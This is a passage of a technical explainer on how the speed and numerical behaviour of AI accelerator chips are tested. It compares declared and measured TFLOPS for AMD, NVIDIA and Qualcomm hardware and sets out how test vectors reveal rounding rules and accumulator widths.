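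With 8-bit numbers, one matrix instruction does twice as many operations in the same number of cycles, so the peak doubles. The 2:4 sparse mode doubles it again. In this mode, at most two weights in each group of four can be nonzero, so the chip stores only those two and their positions, and selects the matching inputs. This lets it process a block twice as long in the same time.

| MI300A format | Operations per unit per cycle | Peak, TFLOPS |
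|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 2,048 | 981 |
| 16-bit, 2:4 sparse | 4,096 | 1,961 |
| 8-bit, dense | 4,096 | 1,961 |
| 8-bit, 2:4 sparse | 8,192 | 3,922 |

AMD can therefore truthfully give figures that differ by a factor of four for the same chip. Because 1,961 appears twice, a tester who finds it in a sales offer has to ask which row it came from.

Some makers don't publish a speed to test against. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its Ascend 910B, and that an estimate from an academic teardown puts the chip's 16-bit speed between 353 and 399 TFLOPS. A buyer who measures 300 TFLOPS can't claim that the chip falls short of its specification, because Huawei has declared no figure.

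### Testing the arithmetic units alone

To test the formula itself, a tester needs a program that does only arithmetic. This microbenchmark loads a few small blocks of numbers into registers, the storage next to the arithmetic units, and then issues the same matrix instruction repeatedly without accessing main memory. The speed is the number of instructions times the number of operations in each, divided by the elapsed time.

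Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran tested the MI300A this way. One of its 16-bit instructions does 16,384 operations, and a matrix core took 32 cycles to run it, which is 512 operations per cycle. Each compute unit has four matrix cores, which gives the 2,048 in the formula. But the whole chip reached only 822 TFLOPS, or 84% of the declared peak. The test program also read two counters, one that follows the chip's clock and one that runs at a constant rate. Comparing them gives a true clock speed of about 1.76 GHz instead of 2.1 GHz. After Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran corrected for the clock, their results matched the datasheet to within 0.02%.

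To find the cause of a low reading, a tester can get the number of units from the driver, the amount of work each unit does from the cycle count, and the clock from the two counters. On the MI300A, only the clock was low. The chip still conforms, because AMD's peak is a theoretical figure at the highest clock.

The measured speed also depends on the choice of instruction. An instruction for smaller blocks should take 16 cycles on the MI300A but took 18. With its default settings, the compiler also added instructions to the test for these blocks that moved results around. A build without those instructions ran 1.4 times as fast.

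The sparse instructions did twice the work per cycle, as declared. But the chip ran them at 79 to 91% of the clock speed it used for dense instructions, so they were 1.57 to 1.84 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran did not measure power in these runs, and name the power limit only as one possible cause of the lower clock speed.

Most programs multiply matrices by calling a library instead of issuing matrix instructions themselves, so a tester can also time a library call. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations, or about 1.1 trillion when M, N and K are all 8,192. Dividing the number of operations by the time taken gives the speed. The MI300A's best library results were 566 TFLOPS for FP16, 590 for BF16 (another 16-bit format, common in training) and 1,080 for FP8, which are 55 to 60% of the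 declared peaks. The library's sparse multiplication was faster than its dense multiplication for only 8 of 25 matrix sizes.

Careless testing can produce a figure far below what the chip can reach. With matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, AMD's hipBLASLt library reached 138 TFLOPS in FP16, which is 14% of the peak, because such a small job cannot keep the chip busy. The library also contains many routines for the same multiplication and picks one automatically. In a program that had just started, the routine it picked could be 35.5 times slower than the best one. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran avoided this by timing every routine and keeping the fastest.

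A test can also overstate a chip's speed. The MI300A ran up to 44.5% faster on matrices full of zeros than on matrices of random numbers, because circuits use less power when fewer bits change, which lets the chip hold a higher clock speed. A seller could therefore inflate the result by using matrices of zeros.

### When memory sets the limit

The arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have arrived from memory. The roofline model compares the two speeds. It needs one property of the program, its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The highest speed the program can reach is then the smaller of two values:

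attainable speed = min(peak throughput, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

On a graph with intensity along the bottom, attainable throughput rises in a straight line and then levels off, like the outline of a roof. It levels off where intensity equals peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. For the DGX Spark, with 500 TFLOPS for dense 4-bit arithmetic and 273 GB/s, that is about 1,830 operations per byte. A program below that value is limited by memory, so faster arithmetic would not help it.

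Generating text uses far less than the DGX Spark's peak arithmetic speed. To produce one token, a language model has to read all of its active weights, and it does one multiplication and one addition with each. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so the model does 4 operations per byte read. The DGX Spark can read 273 billion bytes per second, which limits it to about 1.1 TFLOPS. The thread *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)* gives the example of a model with 3 billion active weights. Each token requires reading 1.5 GB, so the limit is about 180 tokens per second. An owner who got 100 to 120 tokens per second was using about 0.7 TFLOPS, or 0.14% of the dense peak.

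Measurements agree with the model. Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, ran language models on two ASUS versions of the machine. For models that use all their weights for every token, each token took 1.12 to 1.27 times the theoretical minimum time to read the weights. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights reduced the delay between tokens more than adding a second machine did. The switch helped mostly because there were fewer bytes to read.

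A program raises its intensity by using each weight several times after reading it. This happens when a model processes the many tokens of a long prompt at once, and when a server answers many users together. By the thread's estimate, about 450 tokens have to share each reading of the weights before 4-bit arithmetic becomes the limit on a DGX Spark.

Multiplying large matrices also has a high intensity. If each number crosses the memory connection once, multiplying two n-by-n matrices with b bytes per number takes 2n/(3b) operations per byte moved. For 16-bit numbers and n = 8,192, that is about 2,730. Large matrices are therefore suitable for testing arithmetic speed, and the tester can use this ratio to check whether memory bandwidth could plausibly explain a low result.

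### The DGX Spark's petaflop

NVIDIA claims "up to 1 petaFLOP" (1,000 TFLOPS) of 4-bit performance with sparsity for the DGX Spark. In the forum thread *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, a user looked for the speeds in other formats but found none. Anyone testing the machine with 16-bit numbers therefore had to work out what speed to expect.

John Carmack, the programmer known for the game Doom, compared the measured speed of NVIDIA's DGX Spark with its claimed speed in a post of 27 October 2025. He assumed that 1,000 TFLOPS of sparse 4-bit arithmetic equalled 125 TFLOPS of dense BF16, halving the figure once for sparsity, once for the step from 4 to 8 bits and once for the step from 8 to 16. *John Carmack Rips Into NVIDIA DGX Spark* (Law, 2025) reports that he measured about 60 TFLOPS in BF16 and 480 at 4 bits, and that the machine drew 100 watts although it was rated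 for 240. Another developer, Awni Hannun, also measured about 60 TFLOPS in BF16.

Two of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 480 is exactly eight times 60, and eight is also the ratio between 1,000 and 125, so somebody probably calculated it from the BF16 result instead of measuring it. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark / GB10 User Forum* confirms that the 240 watts are for the whole system, not the chip alone. The remaining number, 60 TFLOPS in BF16, is a shortfall only if 125 was the right expectation. PC Gamer doubted this in a report on Carmack's post, because NVIDIA builds dedicated 4-bit hardware into these chips, so the usual ratio between formats might not apply.

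In 2026 the author of the *GB10 really does hit* thread published a microbenchmark for 4-bit arithmetic. It tests four kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Measured, TFLOPS |
|---|---|
| One 4-bit number per byte, dense | about 256 |
| One 4-bit number per byte, sparse | about 511 |
| Two 4-bit numbers per byte, dense | about 511 |
| Two 4-bit numbers per byte, sparse | 1,014 to 1,022 |

An instruction that puts only one 4-bit number in each byte wastes half the space and runs at half the speed. According to the thread, programmers tend to try this kind of instruction first. Only the last row reaches the declared figure.

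The numbers fit the peak formula. GB10 has 48 units and ran at about 2.6 GHz in the test. If each unit does 4,096 dense operations per cycle, the result is

48 × 4,096 × 2.6 billion ≈ 511 trillion operations per second,

and twice that, 1,022, with sparsity. The 4,096 is inferred from the measurement, so this alone would prove little. But another owner had lowered the clock to 1.99 GHz, where the formula predicts 391 TFLOPS, and measured 389.8. Owners of ASUS, HP, Lenovo and NVIDIA versions got 973 to 1,008 TFLOPS at normal settings, or 97 to 101% of the claim.

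NVIDIA's figure corresponds to a clock of 2.54 GHz. At 3.00 GHz, the maximum the driver lists, the formula gives 1,180 TFLOPS. Unlike AMD's figures, then, NVIDIA's is not the theoretical peak at the highest clock, so a regulator could not use it as an upper limit.

The test is also very short. Its printed settings imply that one run of the dense test does about 280 billion operations, which take roughly half a millisecond at this speed. That is long enough to show how fast the matrix units can run, but not whether they can sustain that speed for an hour.

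The BF16 results conflict. Jain's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* reports 99.8 TFLOPS in BF16 and 207.7 in FP8, measured with a program that tries many matrix sizes and reports the fastest result. In the *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics* thread, an owner used the mmapeak microbenchmark and measured 213 TFLOPS in BF16, 214 in FP8, 427 in dense 4-bit arithmetic and 53 in TF32, a format that normally runs at half the speed of BF16.

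The mmapeak results double from FP8 to 4 bits as expected, but BF16 is as fast as FP8 and four times as fast as TF32. The simplest explanation is that mmapeak counted each BF16 operation twice. The corrected figure would be about 106 TFLOPS, which is half the FP8 speed, twice the TF32 speed, and just above what Jain got from a library. If GB10 could do 213 TFLOPS in BF16, it would be odd for Jain's program to reach 97% of the limit in FP8 and only 47% in BF16. But nobody in the thread confirms the error.

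The mmapeak run was slower overall than the later test. Its 427 TFLOPS correspond to a clock of about 2.17 GHz instead of 2.6 GHz. It tested each instruction for three seconds, which may have been long enough for heat and power limits to lower the clock speed.

| Test on a GB10 machine | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit dense | 4-bit sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula at 2.6 GHz, speed doubling with each halving of the format | 128 | 256 | 511 | 1,022 |
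| Owner's 4-bit microbenchmark | | | 511 | 1,014–1,022 |
| mmapeak, as printed | 213 | 214 | 427 | |
| Jain, library multiplication | 99.8 | 207.7 | | |
| Carmack, as reported | about 60 | | | about 480, probably converted |

On this reading, Carmack was about right to expect 125, and 60 was a low result. Jain got 99.8 from the same model of machine in the same month, so the hardware was not necessarily at fault. Software is a likely cause. *Request for sm_121-tuned kernels in cuDNN/cuBLAS* describes a DGX Spark that trained an image model 4.2 times more slowly than an RTX 4080. Its owner believes that NVIDIA's standard libraries fall back on generic routines for GB10. Tests of other machines cannot rule out a defect in Carmack's own, but Hannun's matching result makes a shared cause more likely.

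A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a device falls short of its specification until the tester has ruled out the software, the instruction, the matrix size and the clock as causes. A high reading is much stronger evidence that the device meets its specification, because a program whose operations are counted correctly cannot run faster than the hardware allows. The DGX Spark meets its declared figure of 1,000 TFLOPS under the declared conditions, provided the buyer accepts 97% of that figure as meeting it.

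The owners established this. In *Question on Reproducing DGX Spark (GB10) FP4 1 PFLOPS Performance*, a user asked NVIDIA for an official way to reproduce the 1 PFLOPS figure, and the reply pointed to speeds for particular language models. The later reply in *1PFLOP* cites the owner's microbenchmark as its example.

But few owners will see that speed in their own work. The fastest ordinary 4-bit matrix multiplication in the *GB10 really does hit* thread reached about 375 TFLOPS. *SM121 CUTLASS Kernel Optimization Results* reports that another owner's code, tuned for GB10, reached 356 TFLOPS, or 71% of the dense peak, for the same matrix sizes.

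The microbenchmark's write-up attributes the gap to memory bandwidth, which fits the roofline model only if the program writes 32-bit results. The multiplication takes 481 billion operations, and its 4-bit inputs fill about 38 MB. With 16-bit results, the program moves about 155 MB in total, for an intensity of 3,100 operations per byte. That is well above the corner at 1,830, so arithmetic should be the limit. With 32-bit results, the intensity drops to about 1,765. At the 207 GB/s that owners typically measure, memory would then cap the speed at about 365 TFLOPS, close to both measured results. Jain also attributes the BF16 result to memory bandwidth, but this is harder to accept, because the corner for BF16 is at about 460 operations per byte and square matrices with more than about 1,400 rows exceed it.

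Most models cannot reach the half of the petaflop that depends on sparsity, because their weights do not contain zeros in the 2:4 pattern and adding them damages the model. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran set the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, without retraining it. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 6.39 to 231.

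Software can also keep a machine from reaching the dense half of the claimed speed. The owner who tuned the code found that the default settings of SGLang, a program for serving language models, required 147,456 bytes of a kind of on-chip memory, but GB10 has only 101,376. The server crashed at startup when one common speed-up was switched on. In *NVFP4 on DGX Spark / GB10 is broken*, a customer who bought nine of the machines for about $38,000 complains that the software needed to use their 4-bit arithmetic does not exist. This may be a fair complaint about the product, but NVIDIA's figure for peak speed is not a claim about available software.

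### A laptop NPU at 1.3% of its rating

A claimed speed is hard to judge when buyers cannot program the chip directly, as an earlier dispute showed. In October 2024 the software engineer Pete Warden tested the NPU in a Microsoft Surface Pro tablet, which Qualcomm rates at 45 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Warden, who had worked with Qualcomm on earlier chips, wanted to run a translation app on the NPU but found it slower than the tablet's main processor. A benchmark that multiplied two large matrices reached 573 billion operations per second, 1.3% of the rating.

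A commenter suggested that the memory was too slow to supply the NPU. The roofline model makes this unlikely for large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers has an intensity of about 670 operations per byte, so 573 billion operations per second need less than 1 GB/s. Warden suspected the software, including the drivers and Microsoft's ONNX runtime, which passes a model's operations to the NPU. Warden also allowed that the benchmark itself might be calling the NPU wrongly. The same benchmark reached only 2.16 trillion operations per second on a laptop's RTX 4080, a small fraction of what that GPU can do, so it was evidently a poor way to measure peak speed on either chip.

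The DGX Spark case was settled by a test that bypassed the suspect software, but Warden could not write one for the NPU. Windows did not let anyone outside Qualcomm compile and run their own operations on it. The claimed 45 TOPS may have been correct, but buyers could not confirm it.

Warden published the benchmark's code and asked for help. A reader returned the following year to ask whether Qualcomm had clarified anything, and that question is still the last comment on the post. Qualcomm acknowledges in its guide that a high TOPS number alone does not guarantee good performance, and it refers readers to Procyon AI, a benchmark that times six complete models.

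### Marketed and measured speed in data centres

Late in 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the marketed and measured speeds of AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's H100. AMD declares 1,307 TFLOPS for the MI300X in dense BF16. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the measured speed as about 620 TFLOPS, or 47% of that figure, which made the MI300X slower than the H100 despite its higher declared peak. The survey attributes the shortfall to AMD's immature software.

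The later measurements on the MI300A suggest that software was only part of the reason. That chip has the same kind of compute units and the same 2.1 GHz peak clock. With newer software and the fastest routine for each size, it reached 60% of its BF16 peak. The microbenchmark reached only 83% because the clock fell, a loss no library could have recovered. The MI300A has fewer units and its own power limit, so its figures do not apply exactly to the other chip.

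In February 2025, Sander and colleagues at AMD responded to the wider problem by publishing the highest speeds they could sustain on the MI300X and MI325X in FP16, BF16 and FP8, along with the median clock in each test and the conditions needed to repeat it. AMD's *Posts by Evan Masters* acknowledges that the gap between peak and achievable speed has widened on hardware designed for machine learning. The published results give buyers a much fairer standard for checking a delivered chip than the theoretical peak does, although AMD does not guarantee them.

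SemiAnalysis has moved on to timing complete models. It reports that a full run of its InferenceX v2 benchmark uses close to 1,000 GPUs and covers recent products such as AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B300. A buyer can see from the results which system serves a model fastest, but cannot tell from a low score whether the arithmetic, the memory, the links or the software fell short.

For NVIDIA's B200, power has become the main limit on arithmetic. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, found that good matrix routines keep its matrix units busy for about 95% of all cycles, so there is little idle time left to remove. But the chip reaches its 1,000-watt limit and slows its clock. The time for a multiplication is then roughly its energy divided by the power limit. For FP8 matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, NVIDIA's best library routine used 403.4 millijoules and 482,000 cycles:

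0.4034 joules ÷ 1,000 watts ≈ 0.403 milliseconds.

This works out to about 2,730 TFLOPS at a clock of 1.2 GHz. Dividing by the clock rate and the B200's 148 units gives about 15,400 operations per unit per cycle, which is 94% of 16,384, the nearest power of two. If 16,384 is the hardware's maximum, the units were busy almost all the time, as Liu and colleagues found, and the lower clock speed caused nearly all of the shortfall from the theoretical peak.

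Under these conditions a program can become faster by moving less data, even if the chip was never waiting for that data. Liu and colleagues wrote a routine that took 0.6% more cycles than NVIDIA's but ran 5.2% faster, because it used 5.6% less energy and the chip could therefore hold a higher clock. They point out that the flat part of the roofline may be unreachable on such a chip, since that part assumes a fixed clock.

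The power limit also makes the length of a test important. For the first few hundred milliseconds after being idle, the B200 may draw about 1,100 watts, and it runs 13 to 21% faster than it does later. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each test for three seconds and discarded the first second. NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, causes a different error because it fixes the clock at its base value by default, which hides the slowdown. A contract for arithmetic speed should therefore specify the test's duration and the power limit, along with the number format, matrix sizes, random inputs and software version.

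Published measurements need the same scrutiny as datasheets. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives the B200's FP8 speed as 1,925 TFLOPS in one table and 3,851 in another, which lists it as 96% of the theoretical peak. The figures for 6-bit and 4-bit numbers also differ by a factor of two between the tables, but the figure for 8-bit integers is the same in both. The factor of two suggests a difference in counting, but the paper does not explain it, so a buyer should not use either table to judge a chip.

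A newer chip with a higher peak speed may also run a buyer's workload no faster. NVIDIA's B300 has 1.5 times the peak dense 4-bit speed of the GPU in its older GB200. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares the two on attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. At one problem size, the B300 reached 2,945 TFLOPS and the older GPU 2,998. Attention alternates matrix multiplication with other steps, such as scaling and correcting intermediate results, and these took up a larger share of the time once the multiplications were faster.

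## Number formats and rounding: testing how a device calculates

A speed test counts operations without checking their results. Two fault-free accelerators can multiply the same matrices equally fast and return slightly different numbers because they round differently. Datasheets rarely mention how a chip rounds.

### Floating-point numbers and the accumulator

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like a number in scientific notation. In the 8-bit format E4M3, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, the pattern 0 1001 101 stands for

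+1.625 × 2^(9 − 7) = 6.5.

The exponent bits hold 9, from which the format subtracts a fixed bias of 7. The fraction bits 101 mean 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and a leading 1, which the chip does not store, makes this 1.625. More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more fraction bits put its values closer together. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list the limits of the formats in NVIDIA's recent chips:

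| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 2^-126 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2^-126 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 2^-14 | 65,504 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 2^-14 | 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 2^-6 | 448 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

When a result falls between two values of the format, the device must round it to one of them. From 16 to 32, E4M3 contains only the even numbers, so 17 lies halfway between 16 and 18. The usual rule is to round to the nearest value and break ties by choosing the neighbour whose last fraction bit is 0. This rounds 17 down to 16 and 19 up to 20, so the errors roughly cancel over many roundings. Truncation drops the extra bits, so it always rounds toward zero, turning 17 into 16 and 19 into 18.

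The smallest positive normal value in FP16 is 2^-14, but the format also represents values as small as 2^-24 without the leading 1. These subnormal numbers have fewer significant bits, and some chips replace them with zero.

Each addition may round its result, so the order of additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because FP16 values of this size are 32 apart and the result is rounded to the nearest one. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

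A matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products, and the register that holds the running total is called the accumulator. Suppose an accumulator has 13 fraction bits and holds the number 1. The next larger value it can hold is 1 + 2^-13. If a program adds 2^-14 to it 16,384 times, the total should be 2, but every addition leaves it at 1.

### What the standards fix and what they leave open

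IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires every addition, multiplication and fused multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition with one rounding) to return the exact answer, correctly rounded. It does not prescribe how to add up a list of numbers.

NVIDIA's matrix units multiply matrices of 64-bit numbers as a chain of fused multiply-adds, in compliance with IEEE 754. For smaller formats, they compute a group of products without rounding, find the largest exponent in the group, and shift the other products to the right until their exponents match it, discarding any bits that move past the end of the accumulator. They then add the shifted products as if they were whole numbers and round once at the end. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that a compliant chain needs circuits to round and readjust the exponent after every step, which may not be worthwhile for AI workloads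 that tolerate small errors. They add that when NVIDIA introduced its tensor cores in 2017, there was no standard for this kind of mixed-precision arithmetic, which takes inputs in a small format and adds them up in a larger one.

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes open hardware specifications, standardised E4M3 and E5M2 in 2023. That year it also published block-scaled formats, in which 32 small numbers share one scale factor. A 4-bit number can only have magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With a shared scale of 1/64, a weight of 0.09 becomes 6/64, or about 0.094, and a weight of 0.003 in the same block becomes 0. NVIDIA's NVFP4, the format used for Rubin's headline speeds, reduces this rounding error with blocks of 16 and a finer scale factor.

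OCP defines what the bits mean, but not how a chip must multiply and add the numbers. An IEEE working group, P3109, is preparing a standard for machine learning formats. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, the standard's conformity requirements do not cover sums over many numbers either.

Two chips can follow the same format standard and still give different results for the same matrix product. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) compares NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, with Intel's Gaudi accelerators. Both follow the FP8 specification, but Gaudi always accumulates in FP32, while Hopper uses an accumulator of about 14 bits.

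### Two formats named E4M3

Two formats with the same name can assign different values to the same bits. AMD's MI300A and MI300X use a variant of E4M3 called FNUZ. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026), its largest value is 240 and its smallest normal value is 2^-7, compared with 448 and 2^-6 in the OCP variant.

FNUZ uses an exponent bias of 8 where OCP uses 7, so the same bits represent half the value. All ones after the sign bit means 240 in FNUZ but "not a number" (NaN, which marks an invalid result) in OCP. A program that loads OCP weights into an MI300X without converting them will therefore halve the weights and turn any negative zero into a NaN.

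One multiplication is enough to tell the variants apart. The pattern 0 0111 000 means 1 in the OCP variant and 0.5 in FNUZ, so multiplying it by itself gives 1 in OCP and 0.25 in FNUZ. The MI300X's matrix units use FNUZ, so a seller can accurately list "FP8 (E4M3)" for them but not "OCP FP8".

AMD's instruction names are also easy to confuse. They use "fp8" for E4M3 and "bf8" for E5M2. Khattak and colleagues reverse the two in a side note, although the exponent ranges in their own tests match the correct names.

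TF32 also has a misleading name. Its numbers occupy 32 bits of storage, but the matrix units of both makers ignore the last 13. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the chip reads some NaNs (invalid numbers) as infinity, because they differ from infinity only in those last bits.

### Finding the rounding rule with two sums

The makers do not publish the rounding rules, so testers have to infer them using test vectors, which are inputs chosen so that different designs return different answers.

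Khattak and colleagues used one such test on AMD's MI100. The matrix unit returns its result in FP32, where the first two values above 1 are 1 + 2^-23 and 1 + 2^-22. In the first run, the unit adds 2^-24 to 1, so the exact total lies halfway between 1 and 1 + 2^-23. In the second, it adds 2^-23 + 2^-24 to 1, so the exact total lies halfway between 1 + 2^-23 and 1 + 2^-22. Repeating both runs with all signs reversed shows whether the rounding rule treats negative numbers differently.

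| Rounding rule | 1 + 2^-24 | 1 + 2^-23 + 2^-24 | Same sums with minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest, ties to even | 1 | 1 + 2^-22 | −1 and −(1 + 2^-22) |
| Truncation | 1 | 1 + 2^-23 | −1 and −(1 + 2^-23) |
| Always down | 1 | 1 + 2^-23 | −(1 + 2^-23) and −(1 + 2^-22) |
| Always up | 1 + 2^-23 | 1 + 2^-22 | −1 and −(1 + 2^-23) |

Only the second sum distinguishes rounding to nearest from truncation, because both methods return 1 for the first. The MI100 returned 1 for the first sum and 1 + 2^-22 for the second, so it rounds to nearest with ties to even. NVIDIA's tensor cores truncate their FP32 results and would return 1 and 1 + 2^-23.

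The test can't distinguish truncation from rounding to nearest with ties toward zero, because both would give the same answers. Xie and colleagues therefore also try totals a quarter and three quarters of the way between two neighbouring values. The two sums in the test also can't show where a bit was lost, since the chip might have dropped it while shifting the products and not in the final rounding.

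Another test vector, which adds 1, 2^-24 and 2^-24, helps with this second gap. If the accumulator has only the 23 fraction bits of FP32, each small number is lost when added to 1, and the result is 1. The MI300X returned 1 + 2^-23, so it keeps at least one more bit. Testers repeat the run with the three numbers in different positions, because a chip without the extra bit would also return 1 + 2^-23 if it added the two small numbers first.

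To measure the full width, the tester adds 1, −1 and a small number, and repeats the sum with the small number halved each time until it no longer appears in the result. On the A100 with FP16 inputs, Badash and colleagues found that 2^-24 still appears and 2^-25 does not.

Testers used to have to work out new constants for every chip and format. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), an earlier paper by Khattak and Mikaitis, replaces these constants with formulas that hold for any format.

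### Comparing a software model with the chip

Test vectors reveal only the features that somebody thought to look for. Trying every input is impossible, because even sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10^77 combinations.

Khattak and Mikaitis therefore use the test vectors only as a first step. They use the results to write a program that imitates the matrix unit, then give the program and the chip the same random inputs and compare the outputs bit by bit. When two outputs differ, a person works out what the program is missing, corrects it, and adds a test vector for the new feature. This manual step is the hardest to automate. They then repeat the comparison.

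The first comparison exposed a feature that earlier studies had missed. The test added 2^-23 twice to a product of 2.25 on a V100. When the chip computed the product as 1.5 × 1.5, it returned the correct result, 2.25 + 2^-22, but when it computed the product as 1 × 2.25, it returned 2.25. The chip leaves 1.5 × 1.5 in the form 2.25 × 2^0, but it handles 1 × 2.25 as 1.125 × 2^1. The larger exponent shifts the small numbers one place further to the right, past the last bit the chip keeps.

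This happens often. A model based on test vectors alone gave the wrong bits for 22.5% of random FP16 inputs on the V100, 15.5% on the A100 and 13% on the H100. On the V100, an older model by Fang, Swirydowicz and colleagues (2024) failed on 45% of inputs, and one from 2019 failed on 55.4%. Neither study had released software, so Khattak and Mikaitis rebuilt both models from the published descriptions and had to guess some settings. Their own refined model had no failures in this test.

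A GitHub user, Ivan Komarov, reported that even the refined model disagreed with real chips on extremely small numbers. This happened because NVIDIA's chips do not let the largest exponent in a group fall below −132 on the A100 or −133 on the H100. In one test aimed at this range, the uncorrected model failed on only 0.006% of inputs for the A100, and in another test it did not fail at all.

The loop took longer for AMD's MI300 chips. The first model disagreed with the hardware on one input in a million in both FP16 and TF32. After two revisions it matched the hardware on a million inputs in every format, but a run of 1.25 million then produced another FP16 mismatch. The final version matched on 10 million random input sets in each 16-bit format and in TF32, and on 20 million in the 8-bit formats.

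Khattak and colleagues also calculate how much a clean run proves. If N random inputs produce no mismatch, then with certainty 1 − ε the true mismatch rate is below about

ln(1/ε) / (N + 1).

For 10 million inputs and a certainty of 99.9999%, the limit is about 1.4 mismatches per million. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 4.3 billion steps of the tested size, so a mismatch rate just under the limit would allow about 6,000 mismatches in that multiplication.

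The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. The testers found the mismatches on the MI300 chips when they drew exponents and fractions separately. When they drew every bit at random instead, they found none and would have accepted the faulty first model.

### Accumulators from V100 to B200

The table below lists the accumulator widths from the refined models. It counts only fraction bits, so with the leading 1 included, the V100, A100 and H100 accumulate 16-bit products in 24, 25 and 26 bits.

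| Chip | Fraction bits, 16-bit inputs | Fraction bits, 8-bit inputs | Products per group, 16-bit / 8-bit | Final rounding to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23 | no 8-bit floating point | 4 | truncation |
| A100 | 24 | no 8-bit floating point | 8 | truncation |
| L40S | 24 | 13 | 8 / 16 | truncation |
| H100 | 25 | 13 | 16 / 32 | truncation |
| B200 | 25 | 25 | 16 / 32 | truncation |
| MI100 | all | no 8-bit floating point | 4 (FP16) or 2 (BF16) | to nearest |
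| MI300X | 24 | 24 | 8 / 16 | to nearest |

A wider accumulator does not guarantee a smaller error. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated a method that splits higher-precision numbers into two or three FP16 pieces and multiplies the pieces. On sums of a million products, the V100 model's error was about a hundredth of the B200 model's, even though the V100 has a narrower accumulator. They suspect the B200's final truncation is the cause, and the error shrank when they made the simulated B200 round to nearest instead.

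The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into the 13-bit limit for 8-bit inputs while training its model DeepSeek-V3 on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the accumulation precision at around 14 bits and gives a largest relative error of nearly 2% in a preliminary test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products. A rough calculation gives a similar error. The chip adds 32 products at a time, so such a sum takes 128 steps. If each step lost 2^-13 of the total, the loss would be about 1.6%.

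DeepSeek worked around the limit in software. After every 128 products, its program moved the partial sum out of the tensor core and added it to an FP32 total in the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Shorter intervals would have slowed the chip more. DeepSeek called the narrow accumulator a "hardware deficiency" and asked for higher precision in future chips.

DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), is more exact and describes 13 fraction bits and 22-bit registers. Xie and colleagues also measured 13 and present this as a correction of the earlier 14, although the two numbers agree if DeepSeek counted the leading 1. They found the same width in the Ada Lovelace generation, which includes the L40S. NVIDIA widened the accumulator to 25 fraction bits in the later Blackwell generation, so the problem does not affect the B200.

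On an H100, the precision of the accumulator for 8-bit inputs depends on the instruction. One instruction uses the native 8-bit circuits, which accumulate with 13 fraction bits. Another first converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the 16-bit circuits, which accumulate with 25. A tester who uses only the second instruction would not detect the narrower accumulator.

### Three AMD generations

AMD changed its arithmetic more radically between generations. The MI100 adds each group of products exactly and rounds once, which is more accurate than an IEEE 754 chain that rounds at every step. The next generation, the MI210 and MI250, adds products in pairs and rounds after each addition. It also replaces subnormal FP16 and BF16 numbers with zero, so multiplying 2^-24 by 1 in FP16 gives 2^-24 on the MI100 but 0 on the MI250. AMD restored this part of the number range in the MI300X.

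The MI300X has a peculiarity of its own. When it shifts an existing total to match larger products, it rounds the total down instead of truncating it. Xie and colleagues show the effect with the sum

2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001.

The two products cancel, so the answer should be −0.000001. The MI300X returns −0.25 in FP16 mode because, with products this large, the last bit it keeps represents 0.25, and rounding down turns any tiny negative number into −0.25. A chip that truncates returns 0. AMD evidently knew of the problem, since the 8-bit instructions include an extra check that prevents it.

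The example is extreme. Xie and colleagues found a bias toward negative results in a simulation, but the simulation used large matrix entries and small existing totals. When Khattak and colleagues simulated the split-number method on several chips, rounding down had little effect, and the AMD chips were more accurate than the B200 in the 16-bit formats.

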